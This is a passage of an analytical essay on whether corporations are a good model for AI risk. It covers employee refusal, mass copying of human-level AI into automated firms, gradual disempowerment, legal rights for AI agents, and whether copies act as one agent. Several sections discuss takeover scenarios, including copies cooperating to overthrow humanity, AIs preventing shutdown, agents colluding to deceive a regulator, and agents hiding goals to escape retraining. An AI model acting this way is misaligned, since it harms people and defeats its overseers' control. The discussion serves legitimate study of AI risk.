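2. The outcomes that goal-directed corporations want will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe. Goals that are useful for a while and disastrous later, such as maximising revenue, are easy to find. Safe goals are hard to find, since most goals give an agent a reason to control everything, and it is also hard to make an agent hold the goal we choose.
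3. If most such corporations have bad goals, the future will probably be bad. Either one of them will destroy humanity quickly, or corporations will gradually accumulate power because they are more intelligent than individual people.

Some details of the argument for AI catastrophe, such as the role of machine learning, don't apply to corporations, but Grace doesn't think the argument depends on them. Corporations do things far beyond the ability of any individual, their goals differ from ours, and they seek power. They cause real problems, yet they haven't destroyed humanity and few people expect them to. So those features alone aren't enough to predict catastrophe.

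Grace considers three possible explanations: corporations consist of people who can restrain them, they aren't smart enough, or they aren't coherent enough. She doesn't reject any of these. She says the argument about AI must then mention them, so that it applies to AI systems and not to corporations. Its supporters would have to show that AI systems will be smart enough, coherent enough and free of such restraint.

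One could also reject the second premise in both cases. Corporate goals certainly differ from human welfare. A rising share price doesn't even guarantee that shareholders benefit, since some may live beside a river the company pollutes or own shares in a competitor it bankrupts. But these harms are far less bad than an empty universe, and Grace thinks corporate goals overlap with ours enough that many people are glad corporations exist.

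The record of large corporations is better evidence against quick destruction by powerful AI than against a gradual loss of control to it. A gradual loss could take longer than large corporations have existed, and it might look like ordinary economic growth for most of that time.

### Work that divides among many people

*Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, examines the claim that corporations are already superintelligent and accepts it for some kinds of work. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because its staff can work on thousands of parts at once.

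Other work doesn't divide like this. Suppose a company the size of Microsoft had tried to beat the world Go champion in 2010. It could have picked its best player, but the rest of the staff could hardly have improved her play, so she would have lost. Garry Kasparov once won a chess game against "the World", a large number of people who cooperated over the internet. According to Arbital, corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and companies are usually worse at it than their smartest employee.

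Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three ways in which a system could greatly exceed human intelligence. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, a speed superintelligence does what a person can do, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is best at tasks that break into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people can do work that other animals can't. AISafety.info, a website that introduces people to AI risk, applies the distinction to corporations:

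| Form | Does a corporation have it? | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | No | No number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute |
| Collective | To a limited degree | A company can design every part of a smartphone |
| Quality | No | Ten thousand average physicists would probably not have discovered general relativity |

Corporations are collective superintelligences only "to a limited degree" because Bostrom reserves the term for systems much more powerful than any human group today. He also thinks that a loosely organised collective will struggle with problems whose parts all depend on one another, so that nobody can check any step separately. Pollock's notes on *Superintelligence* quote his examples, which include some strategic thinking and perhaps some scientific breakthroughs. A collective might still solve such a problem indirectly by building a better thinker,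 which is roughly what AI companies are trying to do.

### Breadth and height

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, explains why groups gain breadth more easily than height. A rocket company can employ one expert on engines, another on aerodynamics and another on structures. Together they know more than any one person could, but the company's knowledge of engines is still only as good as its engine expert's. (Miles assumes that the company uses no AI, since otherwise the comparison becomes circular.)

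When a task doesn't divide, everyone can suggest an idea and the company can use the best one. Miles models the quality of one person's ideas as a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. If everyone's ideas are independent, the best idea has these averages:

| Number of people | Average quality of the best idea |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 131 |
| 100 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 165 |

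Miles reports lower averages from his simulation, about 125 for a hundred people and 135 for a thousand, which would fit a standard deviation nearer 10. Each tenfold increase in staff adds less than the one before. A group of a thousand is still impressive, since only about one in 1,700 of an individual's ideas would be as good as the group's average best idea, but the group will never have an idea that no human could have.

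Even this model overstates the company's ability, because people in the same business tend to have the same ideas, and someone has to recognise the best one. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that one observer took for a mistake, and Miles says it more or less won the game. If an employee of the Go-playing company had suggested that move, her managers would almost certainly have rejected it.

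There is some disputed evidence that large human groups think little better than small ones. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* counted significant advances in science and technology on four lists and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of at least a thousand between 1800 and 2000. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. If so, the decline is weak evidence about how well large groups think.

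A company can do more work in a week than any person, but it can't react faster than the people in it, and it usually reacts much more slowly. Miles compares it to a disk sent by post, which carries a huge amount of data but takes days to arrive. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from the American retailer Target. An employee can step in as quickly as anyone could, but anything the organisation's own intelligence contributes, such as a good procedure for dealing with thieves, took months or years of earlier work.

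Miles thinks corporations' slowness to react is a large part of why governments can control them. An AI system might do a great deal of work and also react quickly, since Bostrom expects digital minds to have components about ten million times faster than neurons. It might also improve its own algorithms, whereas a company can't redesign its employees' brains. Arbital notes that very few companies have even tried internal prediction markets, in which staff bet on future events. One reason may be that managers don't want to see their own forecasts proved wrong.

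### Disagreement and refusal

Arbital contrasts corporations with a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to turn everything into paperclips. A corporation rarely pursues anything so single-mindedly, because its members pull in different directions. An executive may pass up a profitable deal because she fears being sued or wants to see more of her children. Some companies fight hard to survive, while others decline because their managers are lazy. Bostrom thinks it is nearly impossible for a large group of people to share exactly the same purpose.

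Disagreement of this kind makes a company less effective at everything, including useful work, whereas refusal is more selective. Arbital says that tobacco companies have sometimes behaved like psychopaths towards the outside world, but their staff would still object to being turned into paperclips. Employees can also talk to journalists, which makes it hard for a large company to keep a conspiracy secret.

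Arbital admits that a board of directors might somehow end up pressing a button that turned everyone into paperclips, including the directors. The discursive dilemma suggests one way this could happen. If the directors voted on each premise of the argument for a plan, rather than on the plan itself, they could approve it even if every one of them opposed it. But somebody would still have to press the button, and that person could refuse. So a company may be largely independent of its members in what it decides, yet still depend on them to carry out its decisions.

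This restraint is not always reliable, since tobacco companies found plenty of people to make and sell cigarettes. Employees have the strongest reason to refuse when the harm would reach them too, as in the paperclip example. They have less reason when the victims are strangers or the harm is decades away. They may also not know what their work is for, as when a clerk approves a single payment.

*Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace, gives another reason for doubt. It argues that anyone learning from human organisations should include the most powerful ones, governments. Some governments have brought disaster on huge numbers of people. Those governments also acted through soldiers and officials, too few of whom refused. Several governments have built large nuclear arsenals and have apparently come close to using them many times.

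The reply also suggests that corporations might have a worse record if governments didn't restrain them. No government would let a large company keep nuclear weapons, but some companies might keep them if they could. In that case, the record Grace cites is partly evidence about governments. The most powerful governments have only one another to restrain them, though none has ever ruled everybody or lasted forever.

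### Rivals and the law

A corporation has to deal with other corporations, governments, the public and the trading partners it depends on. Arbital emphasises that all of these are made up of people who think as fast as the corporation's own staff, and that many of those people are at least as clever. A paperclip maximiser that thought much faster might act before any of them could react. If it also invented technologies that nobody else had, it might no longer need trading partners.

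The law restrains companies partly by holding individuals responsible. A chief executive can be prosecuted for a crime even if the company would expect to profit from it. Suppose a company could gain by having a rival's chief executive murdered. The people it needed to arrange the murder would risk prison, while most of the gain would go to shareholders, so those people probably wouldn't benefit overall even if the company did.

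This kind of restraint comes from outside, but it works only because the members have something of their own to lose. A fine, by contrast, takes money from the company no matter who its members are.

### Whether there is a mind to compare

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) objects that people who study "superintelligences" tend to imagine a mind inside a rational agent with a utility function. This picture began as an idealised model of human decision-makers. Drexler thinks the AI systems that people actually build are unlike minds and provide services by performing tasks.

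In *Why intelligence isn’t a thing*, Drexler calls intelligence a resource rather than an entity. He also separates the ability to learn from the ability to do things. We call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, and an adult intelligent because of what she can already do. An adult with a certain kind of amnesia might keep great expertise but learn nothing new. *The Resource Frame* draws the practical conclusion that we should ask what people can build and how they should organise it, instead of what "the AI" will want.

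A commenter on *How and why to read Drexler on AI* complains that the contrast between a resource and an entity is unclear. A company can illustrate it. If the trading firm bought one program to forecast oil prices, another to draft contracts and a third to check invoices, it would have more intelligence to use, but it wouldn't follow that the three programs together wanted anything.

The objection is less convincing for long tasks. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* argues that the ability to do such tasks goes together with wanting things. In the discussion, one participant says that he can plan the destruction of the world without wanting to destroy it, and that other systems probably can too. The reply is that this shows only that one can do something without wanting a particular outcome, not that one can do it without wanting anything. A narrower claim in the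 same discussion is that language models don't seem to have preferences that stay coherent over time unless a prompt or the surrounding software is designed to give them some. AI agents normally have both a prompt and surrounding software.

Even if Drexler is right, his services wouldn't restrain a company the way its staff do, because a system that performs tasks and wants nothing has no reason of its own to refuse one. If the trading firm replaced its staff with such services, its owners would still set its goals, but no employee could object to an order. The worry would then be about what the owners want, and Drexler's question about how to organise AI systems would have to include who can refuse the owners' orders.

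### Taking away the staff

Most differences between corporations and a paperclip maximiser have little to do with autonomy. Boeing's ability to design airliners doesn't make it less dependent on approvals, and a company whose members all agree may still need its owner's permission for everything. Internal restraint does concern autonomy, because a company acts only through people who also have other goals.

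Suppose the trading firm replaces all forty employees with AI agents that carry out any instruction. The firm is no cleverer than before and its goals are the same, but nobody inside can refuse an instruction. The firm's bank can still call in its loans, its rivals can still undercut it, and a regulator can still fine it. However, AI agents now place the trades, and the threat of prison doesn't deter them. It may still deter the owners, if they know what the agents are doing.

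Grace's logical point still holds after this change. Great ability, goals that differ from ours and a tendency to seek power are not enough to make catastrophe likely, because corporations have all three. But the claim that AI agents wouldn't refuse harmful orders adds a premise that the original argument lacked. The record of corporations is much weaker evidence against this new argument, because their human staff could still refuse such orders.

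It isn't evidence for the new argument either, because forty AI agents that trade about as well as forty people couldn't take over the world, however obedient they are. Grace points out that much depends on how much thinking AI systems can do in total. They probably couldn't take control if all of them together were only slightly more capable than the mathematician John von Neumann, but they probably could if they were as capable as a million present-day civilisations.

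Her critics reply that developers will keep building more capable systems until some can overpower humanity, while a company has no clear way to become more powerful than the rest of the human race. But the capability needed to overpower humanity may also rise, because people will use AI to defend themselves. The comparison with corporations is therefore less reassuring if AI systems lack internal restraint, but predicting catastrophe still requires a separate argument about how far AI systems will get ahead of everyone else.

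Arbital's reply is weaker if AI agents also have mixed goals. The paperclip maximiser can add copies of itself that cooperate perfectly, but it is uncertain whether copies of a real AI would do so. Agents with different goals might waste effort on disputes, as human staff do, and might find it hard to plot together. Many military coups fail because the plotters can't coordinate, and people willing to betray a government have reason to distrust one another.

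But mixed goals don't guarantee restraint. The tobacco employee who objects to the paperclips wants to stay alive, as does nearly everyone outside the company. AI agents could disagree with one another without any of them sharing this interest. If one wanted the trading firm to invest in oil and another wanted it to invest in gas, they might fight over the budget and still agree to deceive the regulator.

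The agents could replace the restraint that human staff provide only if at least some of them had goals that conflict with harming people, understood what their part of the work was for, and could make a difference by refusing to do it. A firm may need weeks to replace a clerk who won't send a payment, but if an AI agent refused, the firm could give the task to another agent within seconds.

Developers could try to create this restraint by training every agent to refuse harmful orders, whoever gives them. Such agents might be more reliable than human employees, who get tired, need their wages and sometimes ignore wrongdoing. But if one developer supplied all forty agents, the firm's restraint would depend on a single training process rather than on forty people with separate upbringings.

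## How copying human-level AI could produce an autonomous system

A firm that can run forty AI agents can run forty thousand if it can pay for the computers. Several writers have argued that copying could turn AI of roughly human ability into a system that people can no longer stop by refusing to work for it. In outline, the argument runs:

1. A developer pays to train a human-level AI once.
2. Running a copy then costs very little by comparison.
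3. Copies can fill every role in an organisation, including management.
4. The organisation therefore needs no human labour.
5. People lose the power to stop it by withholding their work.

An owner could create an autonomous system without intending to, by replacing employees one after another with cheaper AI copies, none of which would need to be smarter than a skilled person. The resulting system would have a great deal of operational autonomy. If it earned enough to pay for its own servers and repairs, it would also come close to self-maintenance, though its goals wouldn't necessarily be its own.

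### From emulated lawyers to automated firms

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson made an early version of the argument, applied to human minds. He supposed that engineers learn to model a brain unit by unit before anyone can write intelligent software. Running the model on a computer would produce an "upload", a program that acts like the person whose brain it came from. A copy of an upload would need no childhood or schooling and could start work at once.

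Hanson's example is an uploaded contract lawyer who has no strong feelings about whether there should be more people like her. She agrees to be copied if the copy's wages would give it a life worth living, even if it starts in debt for its hardware. She keeps agreeing until wages for contract lawyers fall close to the lowest that she or any similar upload will accept. By then, many of the original lawyers have lost their jobs. There are more contract lawyers than ever, but a large fraction of them are copies of her. Hanson expected sellers of such labour to recover training costs as software companies do, by charging well above the cost of one more copy. He also thought people might copy whole teams that worked well together.

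In his later growth model, from *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, wages rise while machines do only a few jobs, because the machines make people more productive at the rest. Wages can fall once machines do most jobs.

Hanson's uploads have human motives, so they could presumably go on strike. Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes groups of related emulations (his word for uploads) whose members would not strike and would accept deletion to further the group's aims. Such a group could save a worker at her most alert, start a fresh copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on quick tasks. The group could also test the loyalty of a saved state exhaustively and replace each copy before experience changed its values. A government could staff its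 army, police and civil service this way, either to uphold a liberal constitution or to make a dictatorship permanent.

In a seminar the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman applied the argument to any software able to replace human workers, whether or not it was made by scanning brains. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, later emphasized the number of copies in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes. He imagines an AI system that can do whatever a person working remotely can do. He assumes for the sake of argument that copies of it cooperate to overthrow humanity, and argues that they could succeed by outnumbering people and controlling more resources. The introduction to a later 80,000 Hours interview, *Holden Karnofsky how AI could take over the world*, mentions tens or hundreds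 of billions of machine intelligences, enough to do most of the world's thinking.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel extended the idea to management in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025). A firm that spreads the cost of training over thousands of copies can afford to give them all expertise in every field it needs. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't oversee 200,000 employees himself, but copies of an AI version of him could replace all 30,000 of the company's middle managers. A central version could absorb what the copies learned. Patel says he is only 25% sure that this roughly describes how such firms will work.

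For his scenario, Karnofsky assumes that the AI copies turn against people. Patel's firm need not do so, which means that whether an organisation could run without human labour is a separate question from whether it would harm people.

### The number of copies

The computers that trained a model can run copies of it once training ends. The number they can run for a year is

$$\text{copies} = \frac{\text{operations used in training}}{\text{operations one copy performs in a year}}$$

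Karnofsky assumes that training a human-level AI takes $10^{30}$ operations and that running one copy takes $10^{14}$ operations a second, or about $3.2 \times 10^{21}$ a year. The operations used for training would therefore be enough to run roughly 300 million copies for a year. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population and more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces.

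Karnofsky based both inputs on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates the computing power that a transformative AI system would need. His figure of $10^{14}$ is a tenth of the report's central estimate. His figure of $10^{30}$ is about ten times what the report expected to be available for a training run in 2036, so it applies to a future system. For a training run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, which is much nearer the scale of recent models, the same formula gives about 160,000 copies.

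| Operations per second for one copy | Copies after a run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ | Copies after a run of $10^{30}$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10^{13}$ | 1.6 million | 3.2 billion |
| $10^{14}$ | 160,000 | 320 million |
| $10^{15}$ | 16,000 | 32 million |

The rate could be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction. Hanson assumed $10^{15}$ operations per second for a brain running at its normal speed. An estimate based on language models is lower. By a common rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. A model with 100 billion parameters that writes 50 tokens a second would need about $10^{13}$ operations per second. But nobody knows whether a model of that size could do everything a skilled person does.

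If the training took three months, the same computers could run about 640,000 copies at once for the next three months, instead of fewer copies for a year. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, gives a larger figure in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He says the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, and that this matches the computing clusters projected for about 2027. A training run ten times larger than $5 \times 10^{26}$ would give 6.4 million copies for three months, so his number of copies is compatible with Karnofsky's rate. His speeds are an additional assumption and matter as much as the number of copies, since a copy that works ten times as fast does the work of ten.

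Copies also don't sleep, so each can work 8,760 hours a year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000. At human speed, 160,000 copies would therefore work about as many hours as 700,000 people, more than three times Google's workforce.

Laboratories report using far fewer agents for their own research. At OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, a research organisation of 2,000 people would get 6,200 agent-workdays each working day. If an agent-workday is eight hours, about 2,100 copies running around the clock could do that much, which is just over 1% of 160,000. The comparison leaves out copies that serve customers, and a laboratory also needs its computers to train the next model. Still, the number of copies a laboratory could run is a poor guide to how much of its own work they do.

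### Skills and reliability

If a model can't negotiate an office lease, a thousand copies of it can't either. Copies can therefore fill every role only if a single model, or a small family of models, has no important gaps, and today's models have many. An Anthropic report on how people use its model Claude found that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer.

Long tasks matter because an organisation's work comes in sequences of dependent tasks. OpenAI's agents recently completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help. If ten such tasks each depend on the one before, and failures are independent, the chance of completing all ten without help is $0.35^{10}$, or about 0.003%. With a success rate of 95%, the chance would be 60%.

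Running several inexpensive copies can make up for some of this. If five copies attempt the same task independently and each has a 35% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.65^5$, or 88%. But somebody has to recognise a successful attempt, and the attempts may not be independent, because copies that share a bias will tend to make the same mistake.

Anthropic's research still depends on people. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in August 2026 that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems. It also said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the speed had doubled. One bottleneck is that people have to review the code, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

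Under Amdahl's law, the part of a job that isn't sped up limits how fast the whole job can go. If AI makes 80% of a job instantaneous and people do the other 20% at their old speed, the whole job goes only five times as fast, and adding more copies of the AI won't speed it up further. If research is going less than twice as fast as before, the parts AI has not sped up must still take much of the time.

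Anthropic has also described a future in which a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. People would then do at most 1% of the work in the first case and 0.1% in the second. They would still set the direction of research, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Such a company would be more vulnerable to a strike in one way, because a hundred irreplaceable people could shut it down by walking out. But a hundred people are easier to satisfy than ten thousand, and the company's former workers would no longer have a say. Most workers could therefore lose the power to shut down an organisation long before it can run without people.

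### Hardware and physical work

Software is much easier to copy than the chips and power stations it runs on are to build. Hanson and Shulman both expected owners to keep making copies as long as a copy earned more than it cost to run. Competition for computers would push up their price, and competition among copies would push down wages, until a copy earned only what it cost to run. So running a copy may cost much less than training the model, but nearly as much as the copy earns.

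Karnofsky expects copies to earn money and use it to rent hardware for more copies, and to find ways to run more of them on the hardware they already have. How quickly they could multiply depends partly on the work they do. If a thousand copies of the trading agent all spot the same underpriced oil share, their orders will raise its price, so together they'll earn less than a thousand times what one would have. Writing software or designing drugs may leave more room for growth, but growth would still be limited by how quickly factories can make chips.

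Physical work is a further limit. Amodei's imagined AI has no body, though it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. He notes that waiting for the physical world to respond may slow it down. Anthropic similarly says that in its most extreme scenario, where AI systems design their own successors, even those systems could not quickly learn what a drug does over decades of use.

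An organisation with no human staff can still need a great deal of human labour. The trading firm could run without anyone in its office, but it would still depend on the technicians who repair its rented servers and the engineers who run the local power station. These workers could in principle shut it down, but they would first have to know what it was doing and have some reason to object. Cutting off the firm's power might also mean cutting off others on the grid, such as a hospital. Companies already depend on many strangers in this way, and those strangers rarely refuse to serve a paying customer.

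### Owners and the off switch

An automated organisation would still belong to somebody. In Hanson's later book, *The Age of Em*, emulations do nearly all the work, and he described this as robots dominating the world. A critic at Econlib (2016) replied that the robots would dominate people "no more than rank-and-file workers 'dominate' shareholders". On this view, people could live comfortably on their investments while machines did the work.

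That would be little comfort to someone who owns no shares and has only her labour to sell. It also assumes that shareholders remain in charge. Patel thinks that replacing managers with copies would remove the problem of employees wanting things other than the company's profit, but would widen the gap between what managers and shareholders know. The AI managers would know everything about the business, while the shareholders would know as little as they do now. Shareholders who can't tell good decisions from bad ones would still have the right to overrule the managers, but would have no good way to decide when to do so.

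The law also gives other people some control. Under present law, the trading firm's AI agents can't hold its bank account or sign its lease in their own names. A court can freeze the account, and a regulator can order the company that rents servers to the firm to cut off its service. These powers don't depend on anyone at the firm, but somebody has to notice a reason to use them.

When copies of an AI system replace the staff, the power the staff lose goes first to the owners, and the AI system may gain none of it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, told Rodriguez in an interview that whoever controls all the AIs in the future "does not need humans". If a few companies each ran a million copies of their smartest models, he said, about ten minds would decide almost everything. He added that nobody can choose the values of those minds, because researchers don't yet know how to give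 an AI system the values they intend.

Owners can also switch copies off, much faster than a union can organise a strike. Karnofsky doubts that this would save us, because he thinks a large population of AIs working together against people would probably find a way to stop people from shutting it down. This assumes that the copies want to avoid shutdown, are willing to cooperate against people, and can do it before anyone notices, and low running costs give us no reason to believe any of these assumptions.

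An off switch only helps if someone is able and willing to use it. In Manheim's story of the company that told its system to choose its own goals, the builders eventually no longer knew how to send it instructions. Owners might also have a working switch but be afraid to use it.

### Delegating until nobody understands the system

Suppose the trading firm's owner at first approves every strategy her AI agents propose. A rival that skips this step gets its orders in earlier, so she starts requiring her approval only for large strategies. After a year, she just reads a weekly summary written by an agent. Other agents negotiate the firm's loans and redesign its software, and after five years no human can explain how the business works. The owner could still turn everything off, but she leaves it on because she doesn't know which contracts the firm would break or whether she would be bankrupt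 by the evening.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that a whole society could lose control in much this way, without any AI system seeking power. Institutions serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people. A state that relies on its citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army has reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think this need may matter more than deliberate steering, and that we overlook it because it has always been there.

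AI could weaken people's influence over both companies and governments. A strike achieves little if the employer can replace the strikers with more copies of an AI. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of national output and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it, so people who lost their wages would also lose much of their influence over what companies produce. A government funded by taxes on AI companies could come to depend little on its citizens and take little notice of them, as some oil states do. An automated force might obey an order to fire on a crowd that soldiers or police officers could refuse. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* similarly argues that AI able to replace human labour gives society less reason to care about people.

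Competition makes this hard to resist. Firms that keep close human oversight lose business to firms that don't, and countries face the same pressure from their rivals. One remedy is for governments to tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. People could then still eat, but they would depend on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues admit that in the milder version, people might stay rich throughout. In the extreme version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until even necessities become unaffordable.

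One objection is that people would notice and fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for including plenty of feedback that makes matters worse and none that slows them down. In 1811 and 1812, English textile workers smashed the machines that threatened their living, and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks today's threatened workers, many of them highly skilled, may organise better than the weavers did. He expects the anticipation of powerful AI to cause upheaval before the AI itself does.

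His examples also show the limits of resistance. He grants that the direct effect of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. The writers had leverage because the studios still needed them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that leverage. Protest is therefore most likely to work early, while employers and governments still depend on the protesters. But it may also be hardest to organise then, because most people will not yet have lost anything.

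Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global, since Europe, China and the United States regulate AI differently and have very different institutions. These differences are a good reason to expect uneven results, but they are less reassuring if the countries that delegate most to AI also become the most powerful, because the others would then have to follow them or fall behind.

The comparison with oil states is also open to question, because Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy. This suggests that something besides a state's need for its people's work can keep it answerable to them. Norway is an imperfect test of what happens when that need disappears, since it already had strong institutions when it found the oil and it kept taxing its citizens.

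Kulveit and colleagues propose measurements that would help settle the matter, including the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the amount of money they spend without supervision. For the trading firm, one could ask how many of last year's decisions the owner can explain, and how long the business would survive if she switched off its agents.

### Legal freedoms for AI agents

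Governments could also hand over some control on purpose. One writer on AI policy has suggested that they consider giving AI agents certain legal freedoms, such as the right to own property, sign contracts and bring claims in court. The argument is that an AI agent with its own goals would have good reason to hide them and try to escape if its developers could retrain it or switch it off whenever they liked. If the law let it pursue those goals openly, it would have less to gain from deception. This argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems can suffer.

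The proposal's author illustrates this with a paperclip maximiser of about human ability. If it steals metal, it risks being deactivated and making no more paperclips. If it is allowed to earn and keep money, it can buy paperclips instead. The author thinks most possible goals are like this one and would give an agent no strong reason to harm people under well-designed laws. Developers could also keep using technical controls. If an AI agent turned out to share our goals, little would be lost, because it could give its income away.

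A critic of the proposal compares it to stopping burglary by giving burglars the money. Whatever the law allows, an agent that would gain by breaking it has a reason to look for ways to do so without getting caught. A paperclip maximiser with the right to own property would get more paperclips, but it would get even more if it also committed fraud undetected.

The author replies that people want different things too, yet mostly trade with one another and obey the law, because cheating usually leaves them worse off. The critic thinks this leaves out how strongly most people want to fit in with those around them, which AI agents may not. The author and the critic also disagree about bargaining. War is destructive, so both sides can usually do better by making a deal, which makes the author optimistic. But the terms of a deal depend on what each side could do without it. If AI agents grow stronger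 while human labour loses its value, people will have less and less to offer.

The proposal is most convincing for agents that are too weak to take what they want by force, but the freedoms would last longer than the weakness. A government might grant property rights to agents no more capable than people, and ten years later their more capable successors might have inherited the property.

Copying makes it harder to let AI agents own property without their soon owning everything. Humans avoid this partly because they take decades to raise children, and their children want different things. If an AI agent could keep its earnings, and every copy saved enough each year to pay for one more, a single copy would become 1,024 in ten years. Hanson raised a related problem in 1994, writing that the principle of one man, one vote might need substantial modification in a world of copies.

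Legal freedoms for AI agents would also remove the human owner from the automated firm. At present the trading firm's owner can close it, and a court can make her pay for the damage it does. If the agents could own the firm, they could hire the technicians, rent the servers and keep the profits, and switching them off might be illegal. A government that regretted this could change the law, but it would then be trying to take property from owners who could contest the move with as many AI lawyers as their computers could run.

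## Whether many copies of one AI act as one agent

Holden Karnofsky assumed for the sake of argument that the copies in his takeover scenario would cooperate. A million copies are in effect one very large agent if they cooperate, and otherwise many separate agents with the same parameters. Courts will face a similar problem. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out that when an AI system causes harm, courts first have to identify which AI did it, which is hard because AI systems have no bodies and can copy, split and merge. What people call a single AI agent is often several running copies based on more than one model.

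### What the agent could be

Jan Kulveit, who wants a theory of agents made of other agents, compares AI systems to plants in *The Pando Problem* (2025). Pando is a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trees in Utah that share one root system. Each tree looks like an individual because someone can cut it down without the others falling, but by some estimates the whole grove is the largest organism on Earth. People rarely have to decide what counts as the individual when they talk about one another. For example, they don't ask whether Reinhold Messner's body or his mind climbed Everest.

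Kulveit lists several things that "the AI" could refer to. Applied to the trading firm, his list looks like this:

| Candidate | In the trading firm | What would end it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One conversation | The copy working on Tuesday's gas orders | Erasing its context |
| The trained parameters | Every copy of that model, including those at other firms | Deleting every stored file of the parameters |
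| The model family | That model and later versions with the same name and manner | The developer abandoning the line |
| The character | Any copies with the same personality, whichever model they run on | Retraining them to play someone else |
| All similar AI systems | The firm's agents and its rivals' agents | A change in how the whole industry trains models |

A model's parameters and its character can each vary without the other. The same parameters can support both the polite assistant that Anthropic calls Claude and a sneaky character that Kulveit names Fraud. A developer could probably also recreate a character by training a different model on enough examples of how the character talks.

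A commenter adds the team, meaning software in which several copies pass work to each other and leave notes for later copies. Its members can run on different models and play different characters, so it fits none of the rows and looks more like an organisation.

A stored file of parameters does nothing, so the parameters can be an agent only in the sense of all the running copies taken together. If we know the parameters, we can predict the copies' skills, their manner and what they tend to refuse. To predict that one copy will sell oil shares while another drafts a lease, we also need to know each copy's context and task, so in ordinary use it is most helpful to treat each copy as an agent. Treating the copies as one agent becomes useful if they pursue something together, and whether they do is partly an empirical question.

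Kulveit thinks that human ideas of individuality lead to two kinds of mistakes about AI. We may expect an AI system to have a stable identity and motives, as a person does, although its behaviour varies a lot with context. We may also overlook cooperation between systems that seem separate but share training and assumptions.

### The case for unity

Human organisations put much effort into contracts, supervision and negotiation because their members want different things. Shulman argues that copies with stable, identical motives could solve collective action problems without laws to enforce their agreements. For example, a group that pays to develop a better emulation would normally need patents to stop others from copying it without a licence and driving down its wages. Copies that all cared about the group's aims could avoid multiplying too much.

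Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs* separates two arguments. The first is general: coordination brings huge gains, shared values make coordination easier, and groups can implement shared values easily, so evolution should favour groups that do, whatever kind of members they have. The second is that emulated brains can share values especially easily and would benefit especially from doing so.

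The general argument is easier to apply to AI models, but it doesn't establish which values the copies share. If the trading agent has learned to pursue a high figure in the evening report instead of profit, the owner who copies it forty times gets forty agents with the same wrong goal, and they may cooperate very well in pursuing it.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that software that can copy itself exactly may have little reason to preserve any particular running process, because a copy can carry on the work. Advanced software agents might also swap memories and skills until they resemble a "functional soup" more than a society of distinct persons. Bostrom suggests that, for some purposes, it would then be better to tell processes apart by their final values than by their memories, abilities or personalities.

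One view treats copies with the same final goal as one agent, however many computers they run on. But it would also include two unrelated AI systems that happened to have the same goal, and exclude a copy whose goal changed. This may be a good way to predict which systems will side with each other, but it is a poor way to assign liability, since a court wouldn't fine one firm for what another firm with the same goals did.

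A copy that has lost contact with another can also predict what the other will do by considering what it would do itself with the other's information. This helps when both need to do the same thing, such as meet at an obvious place, but much less when they need to do different things. If two copies have to check a list of 200 companies without communicating, and both start at the top, they will do the same work twice. If each picks an end at random, they will still pick the same end half the time, so somebody has to give them different numbers or instructions beforehand.

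Shared values may not last either, which is why Shulman's groups replace each copy before experience changes it. A copy of a language model that has kept notes on the oil market for a month may have written itself advice that no other copy has seen, even if they all have the same parameters. Erasing the notes would make it like the others again, but it would lose what it had learned.

### Goals about the world and goals about oneself

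Suppose two copies of a model are helping with a criminal case, and both have the goal of a fair trial for the defendant. If only one has read a witness statement, they may disagree about whether to call the witness. They can probably settle this by sharing the statement, because they have the same goal and neither has a reason to mislead the other.

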